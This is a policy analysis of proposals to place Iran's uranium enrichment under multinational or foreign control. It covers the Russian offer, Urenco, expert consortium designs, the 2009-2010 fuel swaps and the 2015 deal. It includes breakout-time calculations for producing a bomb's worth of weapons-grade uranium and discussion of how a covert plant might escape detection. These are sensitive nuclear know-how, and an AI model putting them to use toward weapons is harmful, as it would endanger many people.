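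How quickly the research programme could make enough uranium for a weapon depended on its size. That April, Stephen Rademaker, an American official, claimed that 3,000 centrifuges could do it in 271 days. If a weapon takes 4,823 SWU, his figure implies about 2.2 SWU a year from each machine. At that rate, the single cascade of 164 machines that Iran was then running would need more than 13 years. Western governments still opposed a plant that small, because its operators could apply what they learned there to a covert plant.

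Iran had warned that the Russian proposal would not survive a referral to the Security Council. On 12 March, a few days after the IAEA board met, Asefi said the proposal was no longer on Iran's agenda, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Says No to Russian Compromise Proposal*. Three days later, Lavrov gave a different explanation in Iran Watch's *Foreign Minister Lavrov Interview with Arab Media (Excerpts)* (2006). He said the joint venture had always been one part of a package that included a halt to enrichment and wider inspections, and that Iran had broken that package by resuming enrichment.

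The offer did not end on a single date. Asefi said on 23 April that it was still on the table, and on 9 May Larijani called it a possible way out, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Reconsidering Russian Enrichment Proposal* (2006). By then Iran had announced that it had enriched uranium to about 3.5 percent.

### What the negotiators left open

The parties never published a full text, and several of the missing terms would have decided how safe the arrangement was:

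- **How long Iran would stop enriching.** In February 2006 the Council on Foreign Relations described Russia's condition as a permanent freeze. Lavrov spoke of a moratorium that would end once the IAEA was satisfied.
- **Who would make the fuel.** If Russia sent back enriched uranium that was not yet in fuel rods, Iran could feed it into a covert plant. A year's supply for a large reactor, about 20 tonnes, would be enough feed for some 26 bombs if enriched to 3.67 percent.
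- **What Iran would ship.** Some accounts had Iran making uranium hexafluoride, others an earlier compound that Russia would convert.
- **Whether Russia could use Iranian uranium.** It contained a lot of molybdenum, which Matthew Bunn of Harvard warned would "gunk up" Russian centrifuges.
- **Where the work would happen.** In December 2005 Russian officials had not yet chosen the plant or the means of transport.

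The length of the freeze was the most important of these. *Russia and the Iranian Nuclear Crisis* (Arbatov, 2006) suggests that Russia may have been telling Iran privately that it could end the freeze once the inspectors had finished, while telling the United States that they might never finish. This ambiguity could have helped both governments to sign, but the threat of attack would have remained when Iran asked to restart.

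### The centre at Angarsk

Vladimir Putin proposed a network of international fuel centres in January 2006, during the talks with Iran. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the first, the International Uranium Enrichment Center, at Angarsk in Siberia in 2007. Kazakhstan took 10 percent, and Armenia and Ukraine later bought 10 percent each, leaving 70 percent with Russia's state nuclear industry. Iran did not become a shareholder.

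The centre at Angarsk gives its shareholders assured access to Russian enrichment services but no access to the technology. Russia had offered Iran a similar black-box arrangement, with a far larger foreign share. Angarsk shows that some states will accept such terms, but it is weak evidence of whether Iran would have, because none of the three foreign shareholders had an enrichment programme that another state was threatening to bomb.

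Russia also keeps a reserve of 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk under an agreement with the IAEA. The reserve, which Russia completed in 2010, holds enough for about two full loads of a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Eligible IAEA members can apply to buy the uranium if a supplier cuts them off for political reasons, and Russia has agreed to release it when the agency asks.

### The Bushehr contract

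Russia and Iran carried out the supply and take-back part of the model without a joint company. In February 2005 they agreed that Russia would fuel the 1,000-megawatt reactor at Bushehr for ten years and take back the spent fuel. The United States had long opposed the reactor, but in 2002 it told Russia it would drop its public objections if Russia took steps such as requiring Iran to return the spent fuel.

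The spent rods have to cool in Iran before Russia can take them back. A Russian expert estimated the cooling time at two years, while other Russian officials told the Americans three to five, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*. The expert assumed the reactor would start in late 2006 and expected no return before 2011. The reactor joined the grid only in September 2011, so the same timetable would put the first return at about 2016. A take-back clause therefore leaves several years' worth of plutonium in the host state at any time, although the host would need a reprocessing plant to extract it.

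The Bushehr contract met the reactor's need for fuel but did not require Iran to stop enriching. Iran said at the time of signing that it would continue to develop its own fuel production. The joint venture was an attempt to get Iran to commit to stopping enrichment.

### Could the supplier cut Iran off?

The main objection to enrichment abroad is that the supplier can stop delivering. Russia's delay in fueling the Bushehr reactor gave Iran reason to worry about this. Russia had planned to send the fuel about six months before the reactor's planned start in late 2006. Kerr reports in *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor* that a revised agreement in September 2006 promised the fuel by March 2007. The first shipment arrived in December 2007. Russian officials blamed technical problems, but American and European officials believed that Russia was slowing the work to put pressure on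 Iran.

Iran proposed adding partners so that Russia would need their consent to stop deliveries. This would make a cut-off diplomatically harder, but Russia would still control the plant and the border. The other partners might also support a cut-off, especially if the Security Council had ordered it.

A fuel reserve protects the buyer better if the supplier doesn't control it. The reserve at Angarsk is in Russia, and it holds enriched uranium gas that a factory must still make into fuel rods. Iran could instead store several years of finished fuel at Bushehr. That would protect it from a sudden cut-off, but it would also leave more low-enriched uranium on Iranian soil. Iran would need to turn the fuel back into gas before enriching it further, which would give inspectors some extra warning if they still had access.

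A second supplier is even better protection. Ukraine's stake in Angarsk did not help it when Russia invaded in 2022. Ukraine could stop buying Russian fuel because the American company Westinghouse had learned to make fuel rods for its Soviet-designed reactors. Iran has had no comparable alternative, partly because of sanctions.

Supporters of enrichment abroad can also argue that a domestic enrichment plant would not make Iran independent. In 2005 the United States estimated that Iran's uranium reserves were enough for 250 to 300 weapons, or roughly 1,400 to 1,600 tonnes at 5,456 kg of natural uranium per bomb. A large reactor uses 20 tonnes of 3 percent fuel a year, which takes about 131 tonnes of natural uranium to produce, so the reserves would keep one reactor running for ten to twelve years. Iran would then have to import uranium, though it could stockpile it in advance and would have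 more countries to buy from than it does for enrichment. Iran would also have to make fuel rods that suited a Russian reactor.

Russia's record as a supplier was better than the delays alone suggest. It eventually delivered the fuel, and in late 2006 it resisted Security Council restrictions on supplying Bushehr, according to Arms Control Today's *Security Council Deadlocks on Iran*. Because Iran has oil and gas, losing fuel for one reactor would be expensive but would not threaten the country's survival. The risk would grow if Iran gave up enrichment in exchange for five, ten or even fifteen Russian reactors, an offer Arbatov thought Russia might make.

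Some dependence also makes the arrangement credible to the states threatening to attack. If Iran reopened its own enrichment plant, its partners could withhold fuel before anyone considered bombing. The more years of fuel Iran stored in case of a political cut-off, the longer it could ignore that penalty.

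## A jointly owned plant inside Iran

Russia offered Iran a share in an enrichment plant on Russian soil, but Iran wanted the jointly owned plant to be in Iran. Foreign governments or companies would buy into it, send engineers to help run it and share the proceeds, while Iran continued enriching uranium, which it claimed as a right under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Foreign engineers on every shift would see far more than visiting inspectors could. But if the partnership broke down, the centrifuges and the uranium would already be in Iran.

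### Iran's offer at the United Nations

In a speech to the General Assembly on 17 September 2005, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said Iran was ready for "serious partnership with private and public sectors of other countries" in enriching uranium in Iran, according to the Acronym Institute's text of the speech. He presented this offer as a step beyond anything the treaty required. He added at a press conference that the partners could include Americans, according to a United Nations summary.

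Ahmadinejad did not say who would run the plant, which centrifuges it would use or how many foreigners would work there. He proposed no limit on enrichment and no penalty for breaking the agreement. In the same speech he accused the nuclear powers of "nuclear apartheid", and diplomats found too little substance in the offer to believe Iran was changing course, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's President Refuses to Forgo Atomic Activities*. The 35 percent share that Iran's nuclear agency offered in November would have left Iran with a clear majority.

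Early in 2006 Ali Larijani, Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, again proposed a consortium. He also said that American and British scientists had suggested modern centrifuges that "permit only limited enrichment". Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, asked half a dozen specialists what this meant and reported in Arms Control Wonk's *Centrifuges & Limited Enrichment* (2006) that no such centrifuge exists. A machine that can enrich uranium to 5 percent can also enrich it to 90 percent. Larijani may have been thinking of a design by two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one American and one British, that relied on Urenco for both its centrifuges and its rules.

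### Urenco as a working model

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and brought their enrichment work together in Urenco the following year. One reason was concern that West Germany might want nuclear weapons, according to The National Interest's *A Really Good Idea*. Urenco was therefore partly meant to reassure other countries about one of its own members, as a consortium with Iran would have to do.

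Britain still owns a third of Urenco, and the Netherlands and German utilities own the rest, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The three governments promised to enrich only through the partnership. Its senior managers and the officials on the body that oversees them come from all three countries.

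Urenco enriches uranium with centrifuges made by a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company, which it owns jointly with the French nuclear company Orano. The firm supplies the centrifuges as black boxes. Urenco's plant in New Mexico uses them, and Americans have no access to the technology, according to the Washington Institute. France's enrichment plant also uses black-box centrifuges.

These plants are weak evidence that the method would work in Iran. The United States and France already have nuclear weapons, so neither has much reason to break open a centrifuge. Urenco also has little experience of sharing control with its customers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Internationalizing the nuclear fuel cycle* (2008) recommends Urenco as a model for other regions but describes it as unsuited to giving consumer countries a share in ownership and management.

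Urenco's owners can also change their minds about the company's purpose. In 2026 Britain asked it to support a military enrichment programme. Britain has had nuclear weapons since the 1950s, so its request does not create a new nuclear power. A similar request from Iran would be what the consortium was meant to prevent.

### The expert designs

The MIT researchers were John Thomson, a former British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden, a former analyst for the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. They drew up their plan in 2005 and began publishing it in February 2006, including in Thomson and Forden (2006), *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements*. Under the plan, Iran, Britain, France and Germany would own a company that leased all of Iran's enrichment equipment, and Iran would promise not to enrich anywhere else. The company's board would hire an international firm to run the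 plant.

The company would begin with Iran's own centrifuges, copies of an old and inefficient Pakistani design called the P-1, and replace them with leased Urenco machines as these arrived. The last of about 50,000 Urenco machines would come after seven years or more. To keep each side's technology from the other, only Iranians would handle the sensitive parts of the Iranian centrifuges, and only Urenco's nationals those of the Urenco machines. Foreigners would form the majority on every shift, as Thomson and Forden explain in The Forward's *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*. Iran would buy fuel like any other customer and take a share of the profits.

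Two years later, the former American ambassadors William Luers and Thomas Pickering and the security analyst Jim Walsh published a plan in The New York Review of Books that required less of Iran. Iran would keep the plants and centrifuges it already owned and share their management with at least two other governments, perhaps France and Germany. The partners would jointly own anything new. Iran's military would have no part in the work, and no nuclear fuel research could take place outside the partnership.

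The authors accepted that no enrichment in Iran would be the best outcome for the United States. They doubted that Washington could get it, because Iran had gone from 164 centrifuges to about 3,000 in eighteen months while the Security Council was passing sanctions. They therefore compared the consortium with a purely national programme, which they thought was where American policy was leading. They also wanted Iran's nuclear agency to gain from the deal, since the agency would fight a deal that threatened to close it.

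A Princeton University group that included the physicist Frank von Hippel and the former Iranian negotiator Hossein Mousavian wanted to change the rules for other countries as well. In *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*, Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014) proposed that Iran hold its capacity roughly level for five years and store parts for better centrifuges under IAEA seal while the parties negotiated a regional plant. One possible rule was that no country could both make the centrifuges and host the plant.

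In *After the Iran deal*, Glaser, Mian and von Hippel (2015) urged the world powers to buy a stake in Iran's enrichment and accept the same rules. Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2015) set out the fullest terms in *Building on the Iran Deal*, where they proposed limiting enrichment across the Middle East to below 6 percent. That would be enough for power reactors and for French-style nuclear submarines, in which some Iranian officials had shown an interest. Ahmad and Snyder (2016) also supported making the Natanz plant multinational within a decade.

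| | Thomson and Forden | Luers, Pickering and Walsh | Glaser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Iran, Britain, France and Germany; others may join | Iran for existing plants; Iran and at least two governments for new ones | Iran, neighbouring states and at least one major power |
| Operator | International company hired by the board | Iran and its partners jointly | Multinational management |
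| Centrifuges | Iranian at first, then Urenco's | Iranian at first | Advanced machines, perhaps made outside the host state |
| Staff | Foreign majority on each shift | Iranian and foreign; no military | Drawn from the partner states |
| Limits | Low-enriched uranium only; no enrichment elsewhere | Low-enriched uranium only; no fuel work elsewhere | Below 6 percent; no separation of plutonium |
| Response to a breach | Centrifuges destroy themselves; owners retaliate | Automatic penalties from the Security Council | Warning from continuous monitoring |

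All three plans carry the risk that Iran could seize the plant, use what its engineers had learned there, or build a covert plant elsewhere.

### If Iran seized the plant

The size of the plant largely determines how dangerous a seizure would be. The Bushehr reactor uses about 27 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 3.5 percent, and Glaser and colleagues estimate that producing this amount takes about 100,000 separative work units (SWU). The formula for separative work gives 98,000 SWU if the tails contain 0.4 percent uranium-235, or 117,000 if they contain 0.3 percent.

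A plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year does 274 SWU a day. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium would take it 4,823 SWU, or 17.6 days. Starting with 800 kg of the plant's own product would reduce that to 1,350 SWU, or five days. A plant supplying Bushehr produces 800 kg every eleven days.

| Capacity, SWU a year | Civilian use | One bomb from natural uranium | One bomb from 3.5% uranium |
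|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | A twentieth of Bushehr's needs | 352 days | 99 days |
| 100,000 | Bushehr | 18 days | 5 days |
| 5,000,000 | Twenty reactors and exports | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The bottom row shows the plant that Thomson and Forden proposed, with all its Urenco centrifuges running. Nobody could make a bomb's worth of uranium there in eight hours, because the table counts only enrichment time and the operators would first have to reconnect the cascades. Glaser and colleagues allow two weeks for that. With those two weeks included, the Bushehr-size plant would need about 32 days to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium, or 19 from its own product. Running the product through the existing cascades again would avoid much of the repiping but waste some of the plant's capacity.

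The cascades would also need time to fill with gas and settle at the new enrichment levels. The table assumes that every machine keeps working after the foreign engineers leave, which overstates how well the Iranian operators could run the plant alone. It also measures time from when they begin enriching for a bomb. If Iran openly expelled its partners, they would have that whole period to respond, but they would have less time if Iranian staff had hidden some of the preparations. In either case, Iran would still have to turn the uranium into a weapon.

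Even with these allowances, a plant large enough to make commercial sense would be far more dangerous than a small one if Iran seized it. If Iran seized a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year and no enriched uranium on site, other governments would have most of a year to respond. But that plant would take twenty years to make one year's fuel for Bushehr, so Iran would struggle to justify it on civilian grounds. A plant large enough to fuel the reactor, at 100,000 SWU a year, would cut the response time to weeks. That is still very small by industry standards, so there would be economic pressure to build a larger one.

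Thomson and Forden argued in The Forward that Iran would be unlikely to risk seizing the plant. Doing so would take property from powerful governments and reveal that Iran wanted a bomb, while leaving it open to attack until it had built and tested one. Luers, Pickering and Walsh also said Iran would risk a military response. Both plans were meant as alternatives to bombing, but they relied partly on the threat of bombing to keep Iran in the partnership.

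### A covert plant and the case of Fordow

Iran would take less risk by enriching uranium for a bomb at another site than by using the joint plant. It had already built one enrichment site in secret, inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was constructing a second enrichment plant, and four days later the American, British and French leaders revealed the site publicly. Their intelligence services had been watching it for some time, and Iran probably reported it because it had learned that they knew.

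Fordow began as a tunnel complex linked to the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iran designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*. Each first-generation IR-1 centrifuge does between 0.7 and 1 SWU a year, so the plant could have done 2,100 to 3,000 SWU a year. At that rate, it would have needed at least 33 years to make one year's fuel for Bushehr. It could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about two years from natural uranium, or in five to eight months if Iran had diverted reactor-grade uranium from its declared plant.

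Iran claimed it had broken no rule. It had agreed in 2003 to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear site as soon as it decided to build one, but in 2007 it went back to an older rule that required notice only six months before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA replied that Iran could not change the rule by itself. A consortium treaty would have avoided that argument, because under the MIT design Iran would have promised to enrich only through the partnership. Any second enrichment plant would have been a breach, no matter when Iran reported it.

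Foreign engineers at Natanz could not have seen the enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, more than a hundred kilometres away, so the partners would still have had to find it. Thomson and Forden thought that the engineers would get to know Iran's specialists and notice what they were working on, which would make a hidden programme harder to run. This argument has some force while a country has few centrifuge experts, but less once it has trained enough to staff two plants.

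Foreign staff could more easily notice missing material, since the joint plant's accounts would no longer balance if 800 kg of enriched uranium disappeared. Iran could avoid that by feeding its covert plant with natural uranium, but it would then need about 5.5 tonnes for each bomb and somewhere to turn it into gas. Centrifuge plants leak very little, so Glaser and colleagues suggest that looking for undeclared production of the gas may work better than looking for the centrifuges. They would also monitor uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. On this reasoning, a consortium would need access to the whole supply chain, not just the enrichment hall.

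Running a joint plant could even help Iran hide another one. In a 2006 critique reprinted by Arms Control Wonk, David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, argued that experienced operators have fewer accidents and leak less gas, leaving inspectors fewer traces to find. They were criticizing a proposal to let Iran run a small national plant, but operators would gain the same experience in a joint one.

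### What Iranian engineers could learn

The technology Iran used at Natanz came from Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs while working there in the 1970s and took them to Pakistan, according to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*. Pakistani engineers developed the P-1 centrifuge from a Dutch design and abandoned it in the mid-1980s, around the time Khan's network sold it to Iran. Alexander Bollfrass, an arms control specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told the UK Parliament that Iran's programme began with this design.

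None of Urenco's owners had broken its agreement, but theft by one employee, Khan, who had access to the drawings, was enough to start enrichment programmes in two other countries. A plant in Iran would be a harder problem, because the host government might want its employees to copy what they saw. Black-box operation is a sensible safeguard against such theft, since people who never see the drawings cannot copy them. But if Iran seized the plant, it would have the machines themselves, and its engineers could take them apart.

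The loss would be serious because modern centrifuges are much better than the IR-1. Urenco's TC-21 does about 100 SWU a year. On paper, about 50 of them could enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb in a year, while Iran would need roughly 5,000 to 7,000 IR-1s to do the same. A hall for 50 machines would be much easier to hide than Fordow. But TC-21s would be hard to manufacture and repair, as Lewis (2006) points out in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, so Iran might learn less from owning them than from owning a simpler design.

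Using Iranian centrifuges in the plant would protect Urenco's designs. But Iran's engineers could repair and replace those machines without help, which would make it easier for Iran to seize the plant. They would also learn to run the machines better. Luers, Pickering and Walsh presented this as a benefit to Iran, whose engineers had not yet got a cascade to work at full capacity. They admitted that Iranians would learn from foreign colleagues but thought it unclear whether the knowledge would prove decisive, or whether Iran would have acquired it anyway.

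Iran acquired much of the centrifuge technology without a consortium. By June 2025 it had developed far better centrifuges of its own and was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Von Hippel and Mousavian (2026) calculate in *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* that a single cascade of 175 of Iran's most advanced machines could turn that material into one bomb's worth every 25 days. The risk of leaking technology to Iran is therefore a weaker objection now than it was in 2008. In a regional consortium today, Iran's neighbours might have more to learn than Iran. The Princeton group proposes including major powers among the partners. These countries already have centrifuges, so they could inspect everything without learning anything new.

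### The proposed remedies

The simplest precaution against Iran seizing the plant is to keep enriched uranium out of it, so that Iran would have to start again from natural uranium. Iran offered something close to this in the talks that began in 2003. Mousavian, then one of its negotiators, recounts in *The Iran nuclear dilemma* (2015) that the packages included a 5 percent limit on enrichment and either the export of all low-enriched uranium or its conversion into fuel rods.

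How much time this gains depends on the plant's capacity. Starting from natural uranium adds more than eight months at a plant of 5,000 SWU a year, but less than two weeks at one of 100,000 SWU. The schedule for removing the product also has to suit the plant's output. Glaser and colleagues wanted Iran to convert its enriched gas to oxide within two or three months. In that time, a plant of 10,000 SWU a year would make less than 800 kg of reactor-grade uranium, too little for one bomb, while a plant supplying Bushehr would make enough for five to eight. The larger plant would have to ship or convert its product every week or so, and the partners would also have to keep stocks of natural uranium low.

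Thomson and Forden wanted the centrifuges to disable themselves if Iran seized the plant. When they first mentioned self-destruct mechanisms, Lewis called the idea "too clever by half" and asked whether any large industrial plant had ever used them. A longer article in Jane's Intelligence Review, which Lewis quotes, explained that operators normally leave centrifuge rotors spinning for years because it is difficult to bring them back up to speed. A rotor could be built so that its bottom bearing breaks if anyone stops it to change the piping, or so that the whole rotor smashes into its casing. Iran would then need years of development work before it could use the machines.

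This would be a strong protection if it worked, but Thomson and Forden said only that it "might be possible". The device works only if Iran stops the rotors, and Iran might not need to stop them if operators fed the product through the same cascades again. A long power cut could also wreck the plant even if nobody had tried to seize it. After years of suspecting foreign governments of sabotage, Iran would have to accept machines that its partners had designed to fail.

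As a cruder alternative, Lewis suggested removing some of the earth above the underground halls at Natanz so that aircraft could destroy them more easily. He admitted that he had not thought through the engineering. Removing the earth would make seizing the plant less attractive, but Iran would also lose much of its protection if its partners' governments, or Israel, decided to bomb the plant for some other reason.

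Foreign control of centrifuge parts works more slowly. If only the partners can make bearings and rotors, Iran could not replace broken centrifuges, and a seized plant would lose capacity over several years. But good centrifuges run for years without replacement, so a shortage of parts would hardly affect an attempt to make a bomb within a month or two. Controlling parts does more to prevent a covert plant, because Iran would have no factory to make centrifuges for it.

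Penalties agreed in advance are meant to stop Iran from seizing the plant. Luers, Pickering and Walsh wanted the Security Council to authorise the plant in a resolution under which Iran would automatically be punished if it nationalised the plant or left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council would then not need a new vote, which Russia or China could block. They did not specify the punishment. Economic sanctions would probably take months to hurt, and Iran could use a Bushehr-size plant to produce enough uranium for a bomb in 19 to 32 days. Force could work that quickly, but the partners would be bombing their own plant, possibly with their own citizens still in the country.

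The precautions are therefore most convincing for a small plant with no enriched uranium on site, but such a plant also has the weakest commercial case. In their 2026 article, von Hippel and Mousavian see no economic justification for a small Iranian programme, since Russia, Urenco, China and France can supply the world's reactors more cheaply. If Iran insists on enriching uranium, they propose doing it under multinational control in a neutral country. They say Iran is willing to accept multinational control but not to move the work abroad.

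## Fuel swaps and the 2015 deal: limits without joint ownership

No government adopted the experts' designs for a shared plant in Iran. From 2009, negotiators focused on how much enriched uranium Iran had and how quickly it could make more, not on who owned its plants. They twice failed to arrange a fuel swap, in which Iran would send enriched uranium abroad and receive finished reactor fuel in return. In 2015 they agreed on much broader limits. While those limits held, Iran continued to enrich uranium in a plant it alone owned, and Israel's army planned on the assumption that it would not need to bomb the plant.

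### The swap of October 2009

In June 2009 Iran asked the IAEA to help refuel the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes. The reactor needs uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. Iran was then enriching uranium only to less than 5 percent and could not make the fuel itself.

After talks in Vienna that October, France, Russia and the United States accepted a draft agreement. Under the draft, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iranian Response to LEU Fuel Deal Unclear*, Iran would send about 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Russia for further enrichment, and France would make the fuel. France insisted that the uranium leave Iran by the end of the year.

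The reactor needed 120 kg of fuel to run for about another twenty years, and making that fuel takes 1,200 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 percent. Barzashka and Oelrich point out in *Iran Fuel Negotiations* that this is, by coincidence, roughly the amount needed as feed for one bomb. It contains about 811 kg of uranium, just over the 800 kg required. Shipping the 1,200 kg out of Iran would have left the country with about 450 kg, too little for a weapon.

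The relief would have been brief, because the draft did not require Iran to stop enriching. Iran produced about 1,450 kg over the following year. At that rate it would have had enough for a bomb again about six months after the shipment.

Iran objected mainly to the order of delivery, because it would give up three quarters of its stock and then wait for fuel from governments it distrusted. Its envoy to the IAEA raised the Eurodif affair during the talks. Mir Hossein Mousavi, who had run against President Ahmadinejad that summer, said the deal would ruin the work of thousands of scientists. Iran then proposed exchanging the uranium and the fuel simultaneously on its own soil, or in small batches. Both ideas would have kept most of the uranium in Iran while France made the fuel, which the other side wanted to avoid. The IAEA's head, ElBaradei, suggested that Turkey hold the uranium in the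 meantime. In February 2010, with no agreement, Iran began enriching to 20 percent.

### The Tehran Declaration of May 2010

Brazil and Turkey revived the plan on 17 May 2010 and got Iran to agree to ship its uranium first. Under the joint declaration (Iran, Turkey and Brazil, 2010), the uranium would be held in Turkey but remain Iran's property, and both Iran and the IAEA could post observers there.

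| | October 2009 draft | Tehran Declaration, May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran sends | 1,200 kg to Russia | 1,200 kg to Turkey |
| Timing | One batch by the end of 2009 | Within a month of a final agreement |
| Iran receives | Fuel for the research reactor | 120 kg of fuel within a year |
| Iran's stock at the time | About 1,600 kg | About 2,000 to 2,400 kg |
| Left in Iran | About 400 kg | About 800 to 1,200 kg |
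| Highest enrichment in Iran | Below 5 percent | 20 percent |

The same 1,200 kg was now only half to three fifths of the stock, and if the higher estimate of the stock was right, Iran would still have had enough for a bomb after the swap. Iran also said it would keep enriching to 20 percent even if the swap went ahead. In February the head of its nuclear agency had promised to stop once foreigners supplied the fuel, as Crail reports in *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel Swap With Iran*.

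Another weakness was that the declaration required Turkey to return the uranium "swiftly and unconditionally" at Iran's request if the other parties did not respect its terms, but did not specify who would judge whether they had.

Brazil felt misled, and had some reason to. Barack Obama had written to its president on 20 April that shipping out 1,200 kg would substantially reduce Iran's stock, and had urged him to promote storage in Turkey. By then the stock had grown. American officials replied that the letter did not state their full position and that they had raised the 20 percent enrichment separately. They also suspected that Iran had agreed only to avoid new UN sanctions, which the Security Council adopted in June.

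That autumn Washington considered asking Iran to ship out 2,000 kg. Iran's stock had reached about 3,100 kg, so even this larger shipment would have left 1,100 kg, which Barzashka and Oelrich judged enough for a bomb. Removing a fixed quantity was bound to achieve less as the centrifuges kept running, so the 2015 deal limited the stock that could remain in Iran.

### How the 2015 deal worked

An interim agreement in November 2013 froze part of Iran's nuclear programme while Iran negotiated with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In July 2015 the seven countries concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The deal took full effect on 16 January 2016. *Annex I*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), contains the nuclear terms.

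| Measure | Length | Planned end |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching at Natanz | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, or the equivalent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No enrichment or nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Inspectors' access to Natanz and Fordow, daily if requested | 15 years | January 2031 |
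| Monitoring of the main centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

The deal cut the number of installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, including those left at Fordow, according to The Express Tribune. Iran could test small numbers of more advanced centrifuges but had to mix the enriched and depleted gas back together so that it accumulated no enriched uranium from the tests.

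The negotiators wanted a breakout time of about a year, and the limits roughly give that. At 0.7 to 1 SWU a year each, 5,060 centrifuges can do 3,500 to 5,100 SWU a year. The permitted 300 kg of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium, or 27 percent of the feed for one bomb. Iran would have to make the rest of the feed from natural uranium, which brings the total work to about 3,900 SWU, or nine to thirteen months of enrichment.

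The stockpile limit accounted for much of the time Iran would have needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. If it had started with the same centrifuges and enough 3.67 percent uranium to enrich further for one bomb, it would have needed only three to four and a half months.

Inspectors also monitored the uranium and parts Iran would need for a covert plant. They could follow uranium from the moment Iran produced the ore concentrate, and they counted rotor tubes and bellows, the parts hardest to do without in making centrifuges. Iran also returned to the rule requiring early notice of new sites, which it had dropped in 2007. If the IAEA suspected undeclared work elsewhere, it could ask for access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree. If they failed, a commission of the parties had 7 more days to decide by a vote of five of its eight members, and Iran had 3 days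 to comply.

The 2015 deal provided more protection than joint ownership alone would have, because it covered the supply chain. But most of that protection was set to expire, and the plant would have no foreign managers afterward.

### Russia's part at Fordow

Two projects in the deal involved foreign partners, though neither would have enriched uranium. At Arak, an international group would help Iran rebuild a heavy-water reactor so that it made less plutonium. Iran would own the reactor and manage the project. At Fordow, Russia and Iran would convert part of the enrichment plant to make stable isotopes, which are not radioactive and have medical uses.

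A dispute over Fordow had threatened to block the whole agreement. Iran had spent too much on the site to abandon it, but Western governments refused any enrichment there, even for research, because the plant was inside a mountain and harder to bomb than Natanz. The solution was to let Iran keep running centrifuges at Fordow to make stable isotopes, without putting uranium in them. *The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists* (Khlopkov, 2025) traces this idea to a Russian centrifuge plant in Zelenogorsk, Siberia, which had made stable isotopes alongside enriched uranium since 1971.

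Under the plan, 1,044 centrifuges stayed at Fordow in six cascades. Russia and Iran would adapt two of the cascades, which held 348 centrifuges in total, and the other four would stand idle. By January 2016, Iran had removed all nuclear material and disconnected the two cascades from the uranium feed. TVEL, a subsidiary of Russia's state nuclear company, began work in 2017.

Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, after the United States had left the deal. It fed uranium gas into two cascades in the same room as the ones TVEL was converting, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran* (2019). TVEL suspended the project on 5 December. Traces of uranium in the air and on the equipment had made isotope production impossible, and the company said it would return only if Iran dismantled the enriching cascades and cleaned the hall, according to Radio Farda.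 Washington had already announced that it would stop exempting work at Fordow from American sanctions from 15 December. By May 2025 all six old cascades were operating again, along with seven cascades of more advanced IR-6 centrifuges.

Russia's presence did not stop Iran from enriching, and Russia responded by leaving. This is only modest evidence against a consortium, because Russia owned no share of Fordow and Iran lost little by ending the isotope project, which had not begun production. It does show that a partner may leave when the host breaks the terms. TVEL could not force Iran to stop, and staying would have exposed it to American penalties.

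### Did the deal make an attack less likely?

In August 2015, Obama described the choice over the nuclear deal as one "between diplomacy or some form of war", as quoted in American University's *President Obama Channels JFK at AU* (2015). He was trying to stop Congress from rejecting the deal, so he had reason to exaggerate the risk of war. An article published by the Council on Foreign Relations supported the deal but disputed that war was the only other option.

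Israeli planning is better evidence, because Israel's government opposed the deal. Benjamin Netanyahu called it a "stunning historic mistake" and said it did not bind Israel. But Gadi Eisenkot, the chief of staff of Israel's armed forces, described it in January 2016 as a strategic turning point. In *The Challenges Facing the Israel Defense Forces, 2015–2016*, Eisenkot (2016) expected the threat from nuclear and chemical weapons to decline for three to five years, partly because the deal rolled back Iran's capabilities and Iran would want to keep the deal's benefits. He did not think Iran had given up wanting a bomb, and he wanted close monitoring over the next fifteen years.

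The army acted on that assessment by moving resources from preparing a strike on Iran to other needs, such as a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, according to Al-Monitor (2021). In *Israel's Iran Policies After the Nuclear Deal* (August 2016), Kaye judged a direct strike on the nuclear sites "largely off the table".

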